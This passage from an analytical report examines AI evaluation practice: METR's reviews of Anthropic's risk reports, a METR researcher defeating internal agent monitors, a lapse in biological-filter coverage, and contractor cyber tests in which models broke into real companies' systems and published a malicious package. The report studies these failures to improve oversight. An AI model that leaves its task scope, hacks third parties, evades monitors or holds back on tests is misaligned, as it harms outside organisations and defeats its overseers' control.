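METR still agreed in May that the risk from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but it thought Anthropic had not shown this. With only the evidence in the original report, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion.

Most of the evidence that persuaded METR came from elsewhere. METR had tested Opus 4.6 itself, and the model had been in public use for months without credible reports that it had largely automated any dangerous field of research. Anthropic had also privately shared examples of the model's mistakes, information on how staff used it, and its scores on a general capability index. METR found this information helpful but still thought it needed outside evidence.

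A calculation with invented figures shows how both judgements can be reasonable. Suppose that a reader starts with a 10% probability that the model could replace a junior researcher. Because of the survey's faults, it would come out negative 80% of the time even if the model could, and 95% of the time if it could not. After a negative survey, the probability is

(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.95) ≈ 8.6%.

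Suppose there were only a 10% chance of months passing without a credible report of this ability if the model really had it, and that an incapable model would never produce such a report. The probability that the model has the ability then falls to about 0.9%. If the reader ignores the survey and uses only the absence of reports, it is about 1.1%. Nearly all of the reassurance therefore comes from evidence that Anthropic did not have when it released the model.

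This seriously limits the use of METR's agreement as a precedent, because a release manager has to decide before seeing whether public use leads to a catastrophe. The March review has the same limitation. METR wrote that it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without major incidents. Neither review shows that Anthropic's evidence would have been good enough on the day of release. METR also said that the May review does not apply to Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model.

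METR grades an issue by whether it threatens the report's main conclusion, so good external evidence can keep a serious flaw in the developer's argument from being rated critical. METR acknowledged in May that without the external evidence, it would have asked for much more information and rated some issues as critical if the answers fell short. A finding of "no critical issues" therefore means that METR believed the conclusion, but it is much weaker evidence that the report was good.

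METR objected to the argument as well as to the survey. Anthropic reasoned that the risk was low for now because Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research. METR agreed that the model could not do this, but was "uncertain" whether that was enough to show the risk was low. If a model ran every experiment, wrote all the code and analysed the results while people only set the direction, AI progress could still speed up enormously. Anthropic also treated AI research as an early warning for other fields, assuming that models would automate it before, say, weapons research. METR thought this was probably right but wanted an explicit argument for it.

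Anthropic responded mostly by correcting the text. METR expected it to disclose the missing survey answer and add the word "modest" to its description of the scaffolding improvements, and removed one significant and one minor issue on that basis. By September, when it assessed Mythos 5.1, Anthropic was also using internal measures of research speed, which are closer to the leading indicators METR had recommended. It is unclear whether METR's advice influenced this. According to a blog post for security readers, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company still rated the risk from automated research as low in August, but with noticeably less conviction.

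### Building a case instead of reviewing one

A reviewer who starts from a developer's report also starts from the developer's choice of threats, tests and claims. METR did raise possibilities that Anthropic had left out, such as rapid progress without full automation. But reviewers find flaws in an argument more easily than they notice that a whole argument is missing, especially when the developer has supplied most of the evidence.

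METR took a different approach in its Frontier Risk Report, gathering evidence itself to reach its own view of the risk. It published the report on May 19, 2026, according to METR's *Featured Research*. For part of the work, a METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic, with access to internal systems, testing the software the company uses to monitor its AI agents for severe misbehaviour. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), the researcher defeated the existing monitors with modest effort, but METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to do the same.

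Reading a developer's report, however carefully, would not have produced that finding. For the Frontier Risk Report, METR attacked the monitoring directly, whereas in the sabotage reviews it could only question whether the monitoring was good enough and recommend that Anthropic have someone attack it.

In *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR lists the questions it would like such assessments to start with. They cover incidents inside the company, whether training may be suppressing signs of worse misalignment, whether internal agents could get away with serious harm, and how much automation is speeding up the developer's progress. Because METR chose these questions, a developer can't narrow the inquiry by leaving a topic out of its own report.

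Independent assessment takes up scarce specialists for weeks, and the developer still controls access to its systems and records. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, although companies give it access and let it use their models for free. An independent assessor also has blind spots, because it tends to ask questions from the field it knows; METR's list, for example, contains nothing about viruses.

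A team that relies on an outside review can say that outsiders examined the developer's reasoning and found certain weaknesses. It needs an independent assessment to say that outsiders looked for the danger themselves. A sentence such as "METR agreed that risk was low" could describe either, so the team should find out which before repeating it.

### The sections outside METR's field

Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report also contained two sections on chemical and biological weapons. METR did not review them because, it said, it lacked expertise in those fields and in cyber security. For the same reason, it did not look deeply into whether AI research gives early warning of automation elsewhere. METR was right to be explicit about this. But the cyber team in the earlier example, asked to sign a page with the line "biology: below threshold", might hear that METR had reviewed the report and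 assume that the review covered biology.

In August, Anthropic disclosed a serious fault in that area. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the classifiers meant to stop a model from helping anyone make a biological weapon did not run on any traffic through Anthropic's human feedback platforms from May 2025 until April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. The fault was therefore present when Anthropic wrote its February report and while METR was reviewing another section of it.

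A biologist might not have caught the gap, because the fault was in which traffic went through the filters, not in what the filters recognised as dangerous. A reviewer needed to ask whether any users bypassed the classifiers, and then ask for records that proved the answer. Records were needed because Anthropic had not noticed the gap, so its first answer might have been wrong, as it was about training pressure in the pilot. METR asked a similar question about the 4% of training environments that a scan had missed. But it did not ask this kind of question outside its own field, which may have mattered more than the lack of an outside biologist.

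Other groups have begun to look at the biology. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* urges Anthropic to develop new CB-2 tests with third parties, run more evaluations with human participants and conduct independent risk assessments. It says that "to our knowledge" Anthropic last introduced a new automated CB-2 test in May 2026. That qualifier suggests that the reviewers, unlike METR, had no chance to send a question and get an answer.

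The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps govern Anthropic, had the authority to request an external review of the August report. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) writes that the Trust had not done so and would want it to request one next time, at least. If that request named the chemical and biological sections, an outside specialist could question Anthropic about them, as METR did about sabotage.

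## The shared cyber-test environment that was not isolated

Nobody had verified that Anthropic's biological filters covered all its traffic, and a similar gap appeared in its cyber tests in 2026. For some of those tests, Anthropic relied on Irregular, a company that builds simulated networks and hacking tasks for several AI developers. Anthropic's prompts told the models they had no internet access, but they did, and in a few runs they broke into real organisations' systems.

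### Three incidents, then four

Anthropic began looking for such cases on July 23, after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken out of a test environment and reached the company Hugging Face. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations that day, according to its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). By the next day it had found three incidents among 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet. It told Irregular on July 27 and published its account on July 30. The two affected organisations it had managed to contact by then had not noticed anything.

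The three incidents involved six runs. In four of them, Claude Opus 4.7 worked on one scenario, whose fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. The model obtained login details and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. In the remaining run, an unreleased research model broke into a company's application but stopped after concluding that the target was real.

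In July, Anthropic dated the earliest incidents to April. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026), published on September 9, added a fourth incident, from January, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The July review, and anyone who repeated its figure, had relied on a search by an AI agent that missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access. Anthropic found these in August while assembling transcripts for METR. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious, so the count is now four incidents in seven runs.

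### Whether it was one fault

Three other developers have since acknowledged breaches during tests with Irregular. Their statements differ a good deal in how much they explain.

| Developer | Form of the disclosure | Unintended internet access | Fictional name matched a real one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Two detailed posts, July 30 and September 9 | Yes, and the prompt denied it | In the four Opus 4.7 runs |
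| OpenAI | Post, August 4 | Yes, and the prompt denied it | Yes |
| Meta | Spokesperson's statement, August 5 | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Google | Confirmation of a press report, September 18 | Yes | In one of three breaches |

OpenAI's (2026) account most closely matches Anthropic's. Its models were in a test that was meant to be isolated, and one exploited a real website with the same name as the fictional target. Meta's spokesperson blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" in a statement that *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Willison, 2026) quotes from CNN. Press reports named the model as Muse Spark 1.1, but Meta had not publicly confirmed this, according to the AI Incident Database's *Muse Spark 1.1*.

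Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm, Google confirms* reports that in May Google's Gemini model entered the systems of three companies, one of which had the same name as the test's fictional target. The other two breaches began with web searches for that name. Irregular told the affected developers in late July, but Google said nothing publicly until The Wall Street Journal reported the breaches. According to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), Google's reason was that the model had stopped itself each time and the safety checks had worked as intended.

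Irregular says that the public disclosures "refer to the same underlying issue" and that it came from a single evaluation scenario. Its *Addressing Recent Incidents* focuses on the scenario with the name clash. But Anthropic wrote that each of its first three incidents involved a different fictional scenario. The route to the internet also varied. In the Opus 4.7 runs, the model's machine had a direct connection, whereas Mythos 5 got online with credentials it found during the exercise.

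So the four developers shared a supplier and an untested assumption that its environments were sealed. That is enough to call this a correlated error. Nobody has published the configurations, though, so it isn't established that one wrong setting caused every breach. (The AI Security Institute's incident, which came to light in the same week, had a different cause, because the institute had given the models internet access on purpose.)

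Comparing Anthropic's results with OpenAI's on the same scenario would have been an unreliable check for the shared problem, because the two sets could have agreed perfectly while both models were online. Only Irregular could see that several customers had the same problem, and it seems to have learned of the problem from one of them. If anyone had noticed what happened in the January run at the time, the April and May runs might not have happened.

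### A claim that nobody tested

The claim "this environment has no internet access" was false. It was much simpler than "biology: below threshold", and Anthropic had plenty of people who could have tested it, so the dependence was translucent in Wagenknecht's terms.

Irregular built the environment and chose the fictional company's name. Anthropic wrote the prompt and supplied models without the usual cyber safeguards to measure their full ability. Both companies could have examined the network before the tests and read the logs afterwards. Anthropic acknowledged that more careful checks by either side might have prevented the incidents or exposed the problem sooner.

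Anthropic attributes the open connection to "a misunderstanding between us and our evaluation partner", but elsewhere in its post it describes a misconfiguration that neither company knew about. If Irregular's engineers thought Anthropic wanted internet access, they may have set up the machines as they intended and the fault was in the agreement, whereas if everyone wanted a sealed environment, somebody made a technical mistake. Irregular's post is consistent with either explanation. The company says that access was made available unintentionally, but it also defends controlled access as sometimes necessary for realism and promises to document each set-up more clearly "to prevent future misunderstandings". An outsider can't tell which company got it wrong without seeing the instructions that passed between them.

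The developer had a part in this as well as the contractor. In a letter to Meta, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) asks about the company's containment, its monitoring and how it authorises tests with reduced guardrails. These questions are fair whoever misconfigured the environment, because Meta decided to have the model tested there.

Irregular has a reasonable defence on some points. Its customers usually want results within 48 to 72 hours, and a single round of testing takes at least thousands of simulations. It normally checks that a fictional name is unused, and the real domain was not widely known. The breaches happened in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. Alarms are also harder to design for a hacking test, because an ordinary security monitor will flag most of what the model is supposed to do.

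Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected to Irregular's postmortem, telling The Record that "a shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident" (*Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*). He also noted that Irregular had offered three explanations for the name clash: human oversight, an obscure domain, and the possibility that somebody registers the domain after the test is written. Each calls for a different remedy, and Irregular did not say which applied. The postmortem does not give the total number of incidents or any criteria outsiders could use to check the improvements. Irregular also wrote that it had waited for public comments from "all relevant customers", although Google's confirmation came weeks later.

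The rarity of the breaches excuses less than it seems to. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, a reviewer who read 1,000 transcripts chosen at random would have about a 10% chance of including a breach:

1 − 0.9999 × 0.9999 × … (1,000 times) ≈ 10%.

Anthropic generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts, so it could easily have missed every transcript in which a model used the connection. But the machine was directly connected whether or not a model used it, so an engineer who tried to reach an outside address from that machine would have found the fault on the first attempt.

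### What an acceptance test would have shown

An acceptance test is a set of checks a customer runs on a delivered system before using it. The table sketches one for a cyber-test environment, based mostly on practices Anthropic has since asked its partners to follow.

| Check before the first run | Expected result | What it would probably have shown |
|---|---|---|
| Try to reach a harmless outside address from every machine the model can use | No connection | The direct connection in the Opus 4.7 runs |
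| Repeat this with every account and credential placed in the exercise | No connection | The route in the Mythos 5 run |
| Look up the fictional names in public registers | No match | The name clash, if the domain already existed |
| Have a person or a reference solution complete the task | The flag is reachable | Any target that was unreachable from the start |
| Set off the alarm on purpose | Somebody responds and the run stops | That nobody was watching in real time |
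| Compare each factual statement in the prompt with these results | They agree | A false statement about internet access |

The second check matters because an engineer who tested only the direct connection might have approved the environment that Mythos 5 used. The fourth check also matters for containment, though less obviously, because in the Opus 4.7 runs and the research model's run, the model looked elsewhere after it had trouble reaching its simulated target. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that agents often look for other ways to finish a task when the target is offline.

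Only the second and fourth checks require much knowledge of the exercise. The others would take little of a 48-hour turnaround, and most of them could run automatically. They need repeating because a supplier can change a network or a stranger can register a domain. Their biggest limitation is that they only find openings left by accident. All six would miss a model that breaches a sealed environment through an unknown flaw, as OpenAI's did in July.

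Testing the statements in a prompt also has to be somebody's job. A sensible rule would be that whoever writes a statement in the prompt must hold a dated record showing who tested it. Anthropic wrote "no internet access", so under this rule it would have had to ask Irregular for the test result or run the test itself, which would probably have exposed the misunderstanding.

### What happens to the capability scores

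Anthropic did not say in July how it scored the six runs or whether it corrected any published result. The direct effect on an average is likely to be tiny, because they were about 1 in 23,500 of the runs reviewed. But runs without a breach could also have been affected. A model that used the connection only to look something up would have harmed nobody, but its score would still not measure what the developer thought it measured.

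The error can go in either direction. Internet access may help a model by giving it tools or information the test was meant to withhold, or it may lead the model away from the task. The Mythos 5 run ended when the session timed out while the model was preparing another package. A marking program that looks only for the flag would probably record such a run as a failure, even though the transcript shows the model working towards a plan for many hours and getting into a real company's database.

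The two effects can cancel out. Suppose a model succeeds in 40 of 200 runs, a score of 20%. In 50 of the failed runs the simulated target was unreachable, and in 10 of the successful runs the model used outside information. If the developer drops the 50 broken runs and counts the 10 assisted ones as failures, the score is 30 of 150, which is still 20%. The original score was right by luck, and no one could have known that without reading the transcripts.

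The breaches are weaker evidence of the models' ability than the headlines suggested, and a cyber team should not treat them as proof of a new level of skill. Anthropic reported that its models used basic techniques and found no complex vulnerabilities. Irregular considered the company in the name clash so poorly protected that most frontier models could have got in. The team should, however, stop describing results from the affected scenarios as obtained without internet access, and mark any negative finding from them as provisional until someone has checked which runs went online.

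The faulty set-up also produced a finding relevant to misalignment teams. In July, Anthropic judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, because the models' outputs had described the environment as a simulation. It withdrew that judgement in September, writing that it should not have made such strong claims based only on those statements. When separate copies of Mythos 5 saw the tool outputs from the incident one at a time, they labelled 79% of them as signs of a real system. During the run itself, the model had clearly labelled them this way for about 1% of its actions. Anthropic now describes its models' reasoning as biased and their behaviour as reckless. A misalignment team that had accepted the cyber team's first explanation would have missed both problems.

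### Changes since July

Anthropic admitted on August 31 that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It now asks every organisation that tests its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to verify isolation before each evaluation, confirm that the task is solvable, state what is in scope and monitor the run live. Prompts should give an instruction ("You should not access the internet") instead of a claim about the environment, because the instruction still makes sense if the isolation fails.

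Most of the evidence that these measures work comes from Anthropic's own experiments on incidents it already knew about. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour. A second kind of monitor, which examines the model's reasoning after the run, missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. Everybody else had also assumed this without testing it.

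The evidence is mixed on whether stating the scope keeps a model within it. Anthropic replayed parts of the Mythos 5 transcript with a reminder of which systems were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but only 40% when it came three turns earlier. The incident runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours, so one sentence at the top of the prompt may not keep the model in scope for a whole run. But these replays started when the model was already well outside its task, and a clear limit at the beginning might have prevented that.

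The AI Security Institute's incident provides some support for monitoring the network. According to OpenAI, the institute's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers three days after the evaluation began, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. Anthropic, by comparison, took about seven months to find its January incident.

Less information is available about the other companies. Irregular says it has disabled the affected evaluation, expanded manual review and set up a team to challenge its assumptions, and it has promised a white paper on good practice. Telecom Talk's *Google Gemini Hacked Three Companies During a Cybersecurity Test* reports that Heather Adkins, Google's head of security engineering, said the contractor had changed its testing processes, but the reported statement does not describe the changes. OpenAI and Anthropic still work with Irregular, according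 to Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines*.

METR has agreed to investigate all four of Anthropic's incidents, initially for eight weeks, with access to employees and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. It is also checking its own evaluations. METR (2026) reported on August 31 that a first scan had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties during them. Anthropic's first scan missed the January incident, so there is good reason to wait for the fuller update that METR has promised.

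## How auditing and intelligence analysis handle specialists' findings

Anthropic and Irregular could each have tested whether the cyber environment was sealed, and neither did. Financial auditors follow written rules meant to prevent this sort of gap. An auditor gives an opinion on a company's accounts. Those accounts may depend on how much oil is in a field or how long pensioners will live, and few auditors know much about geology or mortality. Intelligence analysts also combine the work of specialists, and one of their worst failures, the assessment of aluminium tubes that Iraq tried to buy, is unusually well documented.

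### What an auditor must check

International Standard on Auditing 620, or ISA 620, applies when an auditor uses an expert from outside accounting. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes it, and national regulators adapt it. Britain's regulator, the Financial Reporting Council, sets out its version in the FRC's *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 620 (Revised November 2019)* (2019). The current British edition, the FRC's *ISA (UK) 620* (2025), is an update of that text, and the main checks also appear in the international text that the IAASB (2026) amended in January. The auditor has to:

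1. evaluate whether the expert has the competence, capabilities and objectivity for the job;
2. learn enough about the field to set the expert's task and judge the result;
3. agree on the scope of the work, each side's role and how they will communicate, in writing where appropriate;
4. evaluate whether the findings are reasonable and fit the other evidence, and whether the assumptions, methods and source data behind them are sound;
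5. ask for more work, or carry out other checks, if the expert's work is inadequate.

The standard separates competence from capability because an expert may know a field well but lack the time or resources to apply that knowledge to a particular job. Experts with the same job title can also be competent in different areas. The FRC gives the example of an actuary who specialises in property insurance and knows little about pensions.

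Auditors can often test the source data themselves by tracing where the data came from and looking for gaps. If the data are too technical, the expert may test them, and the auditor then asks about or reviews those tests. The two can agree beforehand who will test the data. Such an agreement would have helped Anthropic and Irregular.

An auditor who has done all this may accept the expert's conclusion as evidence, but keeps sole responsibility for the opinion. In a report without reservations, the auditor must not mention the expert unless the law requires it, and must then add that the reference does not reduce the auditor's own responsibility. Anthropic mentioned outside testers in its summary for Opus 5.5, and a reader could easily think that the testers shared responsibility for its judgement on AI research. Developers should keep naming testers despite the audit rule, because readers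 need to know where the evidence came from, but they could add a similar statement about their own responsibility.

ISA 620 also distinguishes an auditor's expert from a "management's expert", who helps the company prepare its accounts. Someone who played a significant part in preparing the information under audit may not be objective enough to serve as the auditor's expert, whatever safeguards are applied. A developer's biology team is closer to a management's expert, since it works for the developer and produces the finding. The cyber team can still use the biology team's work, but shouldn't treat it as an independent opinion.

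The standard long implied that auditors must not use an expert who fails the first check. The IAASB has now made this explicit for audits of periods beginning on or after December 15, 2026. According to its *Basis for Conclusions* (2026), an international forum of audit regulators was among those who wanted this change. Some respondents worried about countries where experts are scarce. The new rule partly addresses this concern by letting auditors use an expert with a conflict of interest if safeguards reduce the threat to an acceptable level. It has no such exception for an expert who isn't competent. Being stricter about competence than about conflicts of interest seems sensible for AI evaluation too, where most people who know both virology and language models have some tie to a developer.

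### When the other team knows the same field

The auditor of a multinational company also relies on component auditors, who examine subsidiaries or other parts of the group. A separate standard, the IAASB's *ISA 600 (Revised), Special Considerations*, covers these group audits. *Group Audits*, a summary from the South African accountants' institute (SAICA), reports that the revision strengthened the requirements on professional scepticism, two-way communication and documentation. The revised standard applies to periods beginning in December 2023 or later. Tom Seidenstein, the IAASB's chair, told The Accountant that regulators had identified group audits as an area needing attention.

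In Wagenknecht's terms, the group auditor's dependence is translucent. A developer's cyber team is in the same position when it uses a cyber result from Irregular or a government institute. When it uses a biology result, it is in the position that ISA 620 covers. The team can reasonably say that it was unable to judge the virology, but not that it was unable to judge a network connection.

Group auditors can have the skill to check a finding but lack access to the evidence. The IAASB's *Group Audits* lists several aims of the revision, including to clarify what to do when access to information or people, including component auditors, is restricted.

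### What inspectors find

In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) also inspects auditors to check whether they follow the rules. The PCAOB (2017) found "substantial diversity in practice" in how auditors used specialists. Its *Considerations for Audit Firms Using the Work of Specialists* (2025) still gave reminders and included a section on common deficiencies. The law firm King & Spalding's *Auditor Liability Bulletin* lists insufficient risk assessment and audit procedures among them. Inspectors' comments from 2021 and 2022 also covered auditors' reviews of specialists' reports, according to RSM's *PCAOB staff spotlight on auditor use of data and reports*.

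So some auditors fail to do the checks even with a detailed standard and an inspector. These accounts don't give a rate for such failures, and they can't show how often an expert's number was wrong. The inspectors' best-known measure is the share of inspected audits in which the firm lacked sufficient evidence for its opinion when it signed, but an opinion can be right without sufficient evidence. METR thought this was true of Anthropic's opinion on automated research.

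The measure has improved a lot for the four largest firms, but the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be* (2026) calls the change between the 2024 and 2025 inspections "remarkable" and questions it. Better results could mean better audits or milder inspections. AI developers that start reporting how often their teams pass internal checks will have the same trouble convincing readers that better results mean better work.

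### Iraq's aluminium tubes

In March 2001, American intelligence agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy large numbers of tubes made of a very strong aluminium alloy, 7075-T6. The tubes might become rotors, the spinning parts of the gas centrifuges that enrich uranium for a bomb, or the bodies of 81-millimetre artillery rockets. Working out which use Iraq intended required knowledge of both centrifuges and rockets, and the government's recognised experts on the two subjects worked in different agencies.

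| Body | Relevant expertise | View of the tubes |
|---|---|---|
| Department of Energy (DOE) | Nuclear technology, including centrifuges | Usable in centrifuges but poorly suited; more likely for rockets |
| CIA | Its own weapons and centrifuge analysts | Most likely for centrifuges |
| National Ground Intelligence Center (NGIC), part of the US Army | Conventional weapons, including rockets | Poor choice for rockets |
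| Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) | Military intelligence | Most likely for centrifuges |
| State Department's intelligence bureau (INR) | Relied on DOE for the technical question | Most likely for artillery rockets |

The NGIC's opinion did a great deal of damage. The CIA was already inclined to think the tubes were for centrifuges, and its analysts became more confident when the army's rocket experts told them that the innocent explanation, rockets, was very unlikely. In a paper on the tubes, the CIA acknowledged that some in the intelligence community thought rockets more likely, but it cited the opposing view of the NGIC, the "national experts on conventional military systems".

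The NGIC was wrong about rockets, the one subject on which the others relied on it. It considered the alloy unusual for rocket bodies, but Russia, Switzerland and twelve other countries used it in theirs. It considered the tube walls too thick, but they were exactly as thick as those of Iraq's own Nasser 81 rocket. It called the manufacturing tolerances (the permitted deviations in size) excessive without knowing the tolerances for the Nasser 81, the Italian rocket Iraq had copied it from, or comparable American rockets. Its analysts mostly worked on Soviet weapons, a related field but not the one they were asked about.

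The missing facts were available. The US Department of Energy had described the Nasser 81's tubes in detail in August 2001, though the NGIC's two main rocket analysts said they never received the report. In another note, the department recorded that in 1996 Iraq had declared a stock of more than 65,000 such tubes. A CIA officer suggested getting the specifications of the Italian rocket, but the agency rejected the idea in September 2002 because it had already decided that the tubes were for centrifuges.

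The dispute about centrifuges was harder to settle. A DOE laboratory found that tubes of this diameter could enrich uranium, but that a machine built with them would have only a fifth to a quarter of the capacity of Iraq's prototype from before the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 of these machines to make enough material for one bomb a year. The CIA replied that Iraq would build what it could rather than the best design. CIA contractors then spun the tubes to test whether they were strong enough. Their first results, from January 2003, suggested that the tubes were too weak. Their corrected results persuaded the CIA that the tubes were strong enough, but DOE did not accept the correction. A lay reader could not have determined which side was right, but could have seen that the specialists still disagreed.

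After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, which searched for the suspected weapons, concluded that the rocket programme best explained the tubes and found no evidence that Iraq meant them for centrifuges. Some oddities remained, such as Iraq's willingness to use lower-quality local tubes for the same rockets while ordering better ones abroad. The evidence was less one-sided at the time than it looks now. This is also a single case, which investigators studied because the judgement had failed, so it can't show how often specialists mislead a joint estimate.

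### How the estimate recorded dissent

The agencies combined their views in a National Intelligence Estimate in October 2002. At the meeting to agree the text, the agencies responsible for intercepted communications and satellite imagery sided with the CIA and DIA, while DOE and INR dissented. But neither the intercept agency nor the imagery agency specialised in rockets or centrifuges, and the CIA had taken much of its confidence about rockets from the NGIC. The four votes were therefore much weaker evidence than four separate assessments would have been.

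The disagreement did appear in the text. According to *Key Judgments [from October 2002 NIE]* (2002), most agencies saw "compelling evidence" that Iraq was rebuilding its enrichment programme, partly because of the tubes. DOE's dissent on the tubes is one bracketed sentence after that statement, and it begins with DOE's agreement that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme. A hurried reader would probably have counted DOE among the agencies that agreed. INR's dissent is in a separate statement near the end.

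INR is a good model for a non-specialist team. When it had to choose between the specialists, it accepted DOE's judgement on whether the tubes suited centrifuges, a question in DOE's field. It then added reasons that needed no engineering expertise, including the very large quantities, the way the Iraqis tested the tubes and how little they did to keep the purchase secret.

Following DOE on everything would still have been a mistake. Although DOE was right on the technical question, it wrongly concluded on other grounds that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme. Those grounds included reports, based on forged documents, that Iraq was seeking uranium from Niger. DOE's engineers had no special advantage in judging whether the programme had restarted.

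Later documents left the dissents out. A Senate committee's *Analysis of Iraq's Currently Accurate, Full and Complete Disclosure* describes two assessments of Iraq's weapons declaration, both with "U.S. analysis" in the title, that omitted the known views of INR and DOE on the tubes. One of them, from December 17, 2002, went to the President. A dissent in the full report does little for someone who receives only a later summary, and a one-page release memo could similarly omit a caveat that appears in the system card.

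Findings also influenced analysts in other fields. A senior chemical weapons analyst recalled that his team had been coming to think Iraq didn't have much of a chemical programme. Then a source called Curveball reported that Iraq had mobile biological weapons plants. The chemical analysts reasoned that a country hiding one programme was probably hiding the other, and they moved away from their earlier view. Curveball had made his story up, so the chemical estimate now contained an error from the biological weapons reporting. A reader who saw that the two estimates agreed might have taken each as support for the other.

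### When every result fits the theory

Iraq had hidden a large nuclear programme before 1991, and the analysts were determined not to be fooled again. When Iraq said that the tubes were for rockets, the NGIC called this "a poorly disguised cover story". The analysts took evidence for rockets as a sign that Iraq was lying, and therefore that the tubes were for centrifuges, so by then it was hard to imagine anything that could have changed their minds.

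Evaluation awareness can lead to the same mistake. If a model fails a biology test, a misalignment researcher can say it was holding back. If its written reasoning shows no sign of this, the researcher can say it hides its reasoning well. Both are possible, and a team would be naive to ignore them. But if the researcher would reach the same conclusion whatever the transcripts contained, the transcripts are not evidence for it. Before testing, the biology and misalignment teams could agree on what would count as a sign of holding back and what result would make them less worried.

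Evaluation teams may also make the opposite mistake from the Iraq analysts, who in effect demanded proof that Iraq had no weapons. A developer eager to release a model could demand proof that it is dangerous and dismiss worrying results over any flaw.

### What a non-biologist can still ask

The cyber team can apply the ISA 620 checks to the line "biology: below threshold" without judging any virology. The questions below are for the biology team. The last column gives invented examples of answers that should stop the cyber team from signing without a caveat.

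| Check | Question | Worrying answer |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Did anyone judge tasks outside their own specialty? | "Our virologist also rated the toxin tasks." |
| Capability | How long did each expert have with the model, and what did they not get round to? | "Four hours. Nobody tried the search tools." |
| Objectivity | Who chose the experts, and who asked for changes to the draft? | "The manager who sets the release date." |
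| Scope | What exactly did you ask the experts, and does it match the threshold? | "Whether the model beats a web search." |
| Findings | Which result came closest to the threshold, and who disagreed? | "One expert did, but we reported the average." |
| Fit with other evidence | Had you read the misalignment team's findings when you decided? | "They came in later." |
| Assumptions | What must be true for a failed task to show that the model lacks the ability? | "We assumed that it was trying." |
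| Methods | What did you compare the model with, and do you have those figures? | "We know roughly what experts can do." |
| Source data | Which version produced the transcripts, and who checked the logs and answer key? | "The supplier does that, we think." |
| Later events | What has changed since you finished testing? | "There is a newer snapshot." |
| Remedy | What result would have made you write "above threshold"? | "We'd have to discuss it." |

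The question about methods would probably have exposed the weakness in the NGIC's analysis. If asked which rocket they had compared the tubes with and what its tolerances were, its analysts would have had to admit that they didn't know. The question about later events has a precedent in auditing. ISA 620 suggests asking whether an expert's conclusions take account of events after the period examined.

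The answers should change the statement the cyber team signs. Suppose the biology lead says that two virologists had 40 hours each with an earlier snapshot of the model, that one of them thought it was at the threshold, and that nobody has searched the transcripts for signs of holding back. The statement could then read: "The biology team judges the model below the threshold. One of its two experts disagrees. The tests used an earlier snapshot, and nobody has checked whether the model was holding back." This is longer than the original, but a release manager can act on it, for example by ordering the transcript search.

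These questions work best for finding missing work and worst for finding sincere technical mistakes. If both virologists wrongly believe that a laboratory step is beyond the model, they will answer all eleven questions well, and the cyber team will need another biologist to catch the error. ISA 620 suggests consulting a second expert when the first one's findings don't fit the other evidence, but a relying team usually has no reason to do so when everything appears to fit. This is a serious weakness in the method, and Goldman's tests for choosing between experts share it.

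### Where the comparison breaks down

Auditors can measure an expert's work against accounting rules. Under ISA 620, they consider whether the expert's methods are generally accepted in the field and consistent with the reporting rules that apply to the accounts. Dangerous-capability evaluation is too young for either test to be worth much. Developers write their own thresholds, and wide use of a method is weak evidence that it works, because every team may share the same fault, as happened with the hacking tasks that had missing files.

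Company law generally gives auditors a right to the company's records, and an auditor who can't get enough evidence may have to say so in a modified opinion, which investors and lenders will read. AI evaluators have only the access the developer grants them, and an internal cyber team's refusal to sign may have no effect beyond annoying its manager. Proposals for AI audits, covered in a later section, are meant to change this. The comparison with auditors fits the person who writes a developer's overall judgement better than it fits the cyber team, because that person can insist on answers and has something like an auditor's responsibility for the result.

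Auditors also have an easier task than evaluation teams in one respect. An accounting expert usually estimates a quantity, such as the value of a building, and the auditor can compare it with last year's figure or the price of the building next door. A biology team estimates what a new model could do in the hands of somebody who has not yet tried. Intelligence analysts are closer to that position, since they judge hidden abilities from partial evidence under time pressure. Most developers have only one biology team, whereas the analysts had rival specialists in the same government and still got it wrong, even though one agency already had the right answer in its files.

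## Reporting standards and shared test protocols

The cyber team would have to ask far fewer than eleven questions if the biology team had already answered most of them in its report. A reporting standard lists the facts that a report must give about each test. A report can meet this standard even if the test it describes was poor, whereas an evidence standard sets the minimum that a finding must meet before others may rely on it.

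### What reports have left out

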